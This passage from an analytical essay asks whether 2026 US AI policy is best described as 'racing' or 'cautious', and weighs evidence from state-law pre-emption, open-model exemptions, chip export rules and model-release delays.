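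The evidence from 2026 partly supports calling US policy racing. The White House favoured overriding state laws and exempted open models from review. The delays in June suggest caution, though someone who calls the policy racing could answer that they lasted only weeks and didn't stop anyone from training the next model. On this view, the government gave up some sales but barely slowed AI development. A mandatory limit on how fast labs develop AI would be clearer evidence of caution, but the administration has shown no interest in one.

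Suppose that the positions on state laws and open models each have a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of racing, and that the June delays have one of 3 to 1 in favour of caution. These ratios are also invented. The delays cancel out one of the two positions, so the three together favour racing by 3 to 1. An observer who started from even odds would put the chance of a racing administration at 75%, and one who read the delays as self-protection would put it higher.

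A greater difficulty is that the Biden administration passes the same test. It required reports on large training runs and put safeguards on the government's own use of AI, but it never limited how fast a lab could improve its models. If refusing such a limit counts as racing, both administrations were racing, and the label doesn't distinguish them. Treating a reporting duty as enough to make a government cautious would distinguish them, but only by a fairly small difference in how labs had to behave.

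The label is also of little use for predicting policy toward China. In January 2026 Trump's administration opened the way for sales of H200 chips to Chinese buyers, and in November it restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies. Racers had arguments for both decisions. The label "racing" would have given a chip company some idea of how the administration would treat a domestic cap on training, but almost no idea of whether the company could sell its chips in China.

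### The case that the government has no single aim

Another answer is that the label is meaningless because US policy has no single author whose aims it could describe. A president, a regulator and 535 members of Congress all make policy, and they want different things. Calling the result racing or cautious is like calling a negotiated contract generous, when each clause may have been won by a different party.

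No single priority produced the US record on pre-empting state AI laws. The White House wants to stop these laws, the Senate voted overwhelmingly to protect them in 2025, and two House members from opposite parties tried to combine a freeze on them with audits. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with Trump's order from ten days earlier, which disclaimed any licensing of new models.

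But disagreement between institutions explains only part of the inconsistency. BIS wrote both the rule that eased H200 sales and the rule that restricted renting, in the same year and under the same president. Officials at one agency can change course because they learn something, a scandal embarrasses them, or their superiors change their minds. The White House can also settle disputes between agencies, as it did when it decided which models the review would cover.

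This answer would also rule out calling a company's strategy aggressive whenever its divisions disagree, yet investors can sensibly call it that if the company keeps borrowing to expand. US policy can likewise have an overall result that nobody in Washington intended. As of December 2026, federal law has set no limit, under either party, on how quickly a lab may make its models more capable. That is a fact about the policy as a whole, and it supports a claim about the pace of AI, but not a claim that the government prefers racing to caution on every subject.

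### The case for labelling single decisions

The labels "racing" and "cautious" can arguably fit single decisions but not US policy as a whole. A decision has a date, a text, a person who made it and an alternative that person rejected, so an analyst can test it by aim, supporters, effect, design and alternative. To label the whole policy, the analyst would first have to decide how much weight to give a chip rule relative to a testing agreement, and people who favor racing would weigh them differently from people who favor caution.

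The White House, for example, chose to exempt open-weight models rather than include them in a voluntary review that would have placed little burden on their developers. "Racing" describes that choice reasonably well, as long as the analyst adds that it means competing for users rather than protecting a lead. The memorandum's list of prohibited government uses was a cautious decision for a similar reason, because Biden could have told agencies to adopt AI without one.

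Some individual decisions are still hard to label as racing or cautious. Officials had a security reason to hold back Anthropic's models, and perhaps a political one. The June draft on state laws would remove some restraints through its freeze and add others through its audits, so an analyst would have to label the two parts separately.

One argument for labeling whole governments is that voters and foreign governments can't study every decision and need a summary. But a summary of how the US government has handled particular conflicts would be more useful than a one-word label to, for example, Chinese officials trying to guess whether the US would keep an agreement to slow down. They would learn that Trump's administration has delayed a model's release by weeks when the model threatened the government's own networks, that it has left open models outside its review, and that Trump's stated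 condition for guardrails is not falling far behind China. If they were told only that the US is racing, they might conclude that no offer could interest it, even though a verified limit on both countries would meet Trump's condition.
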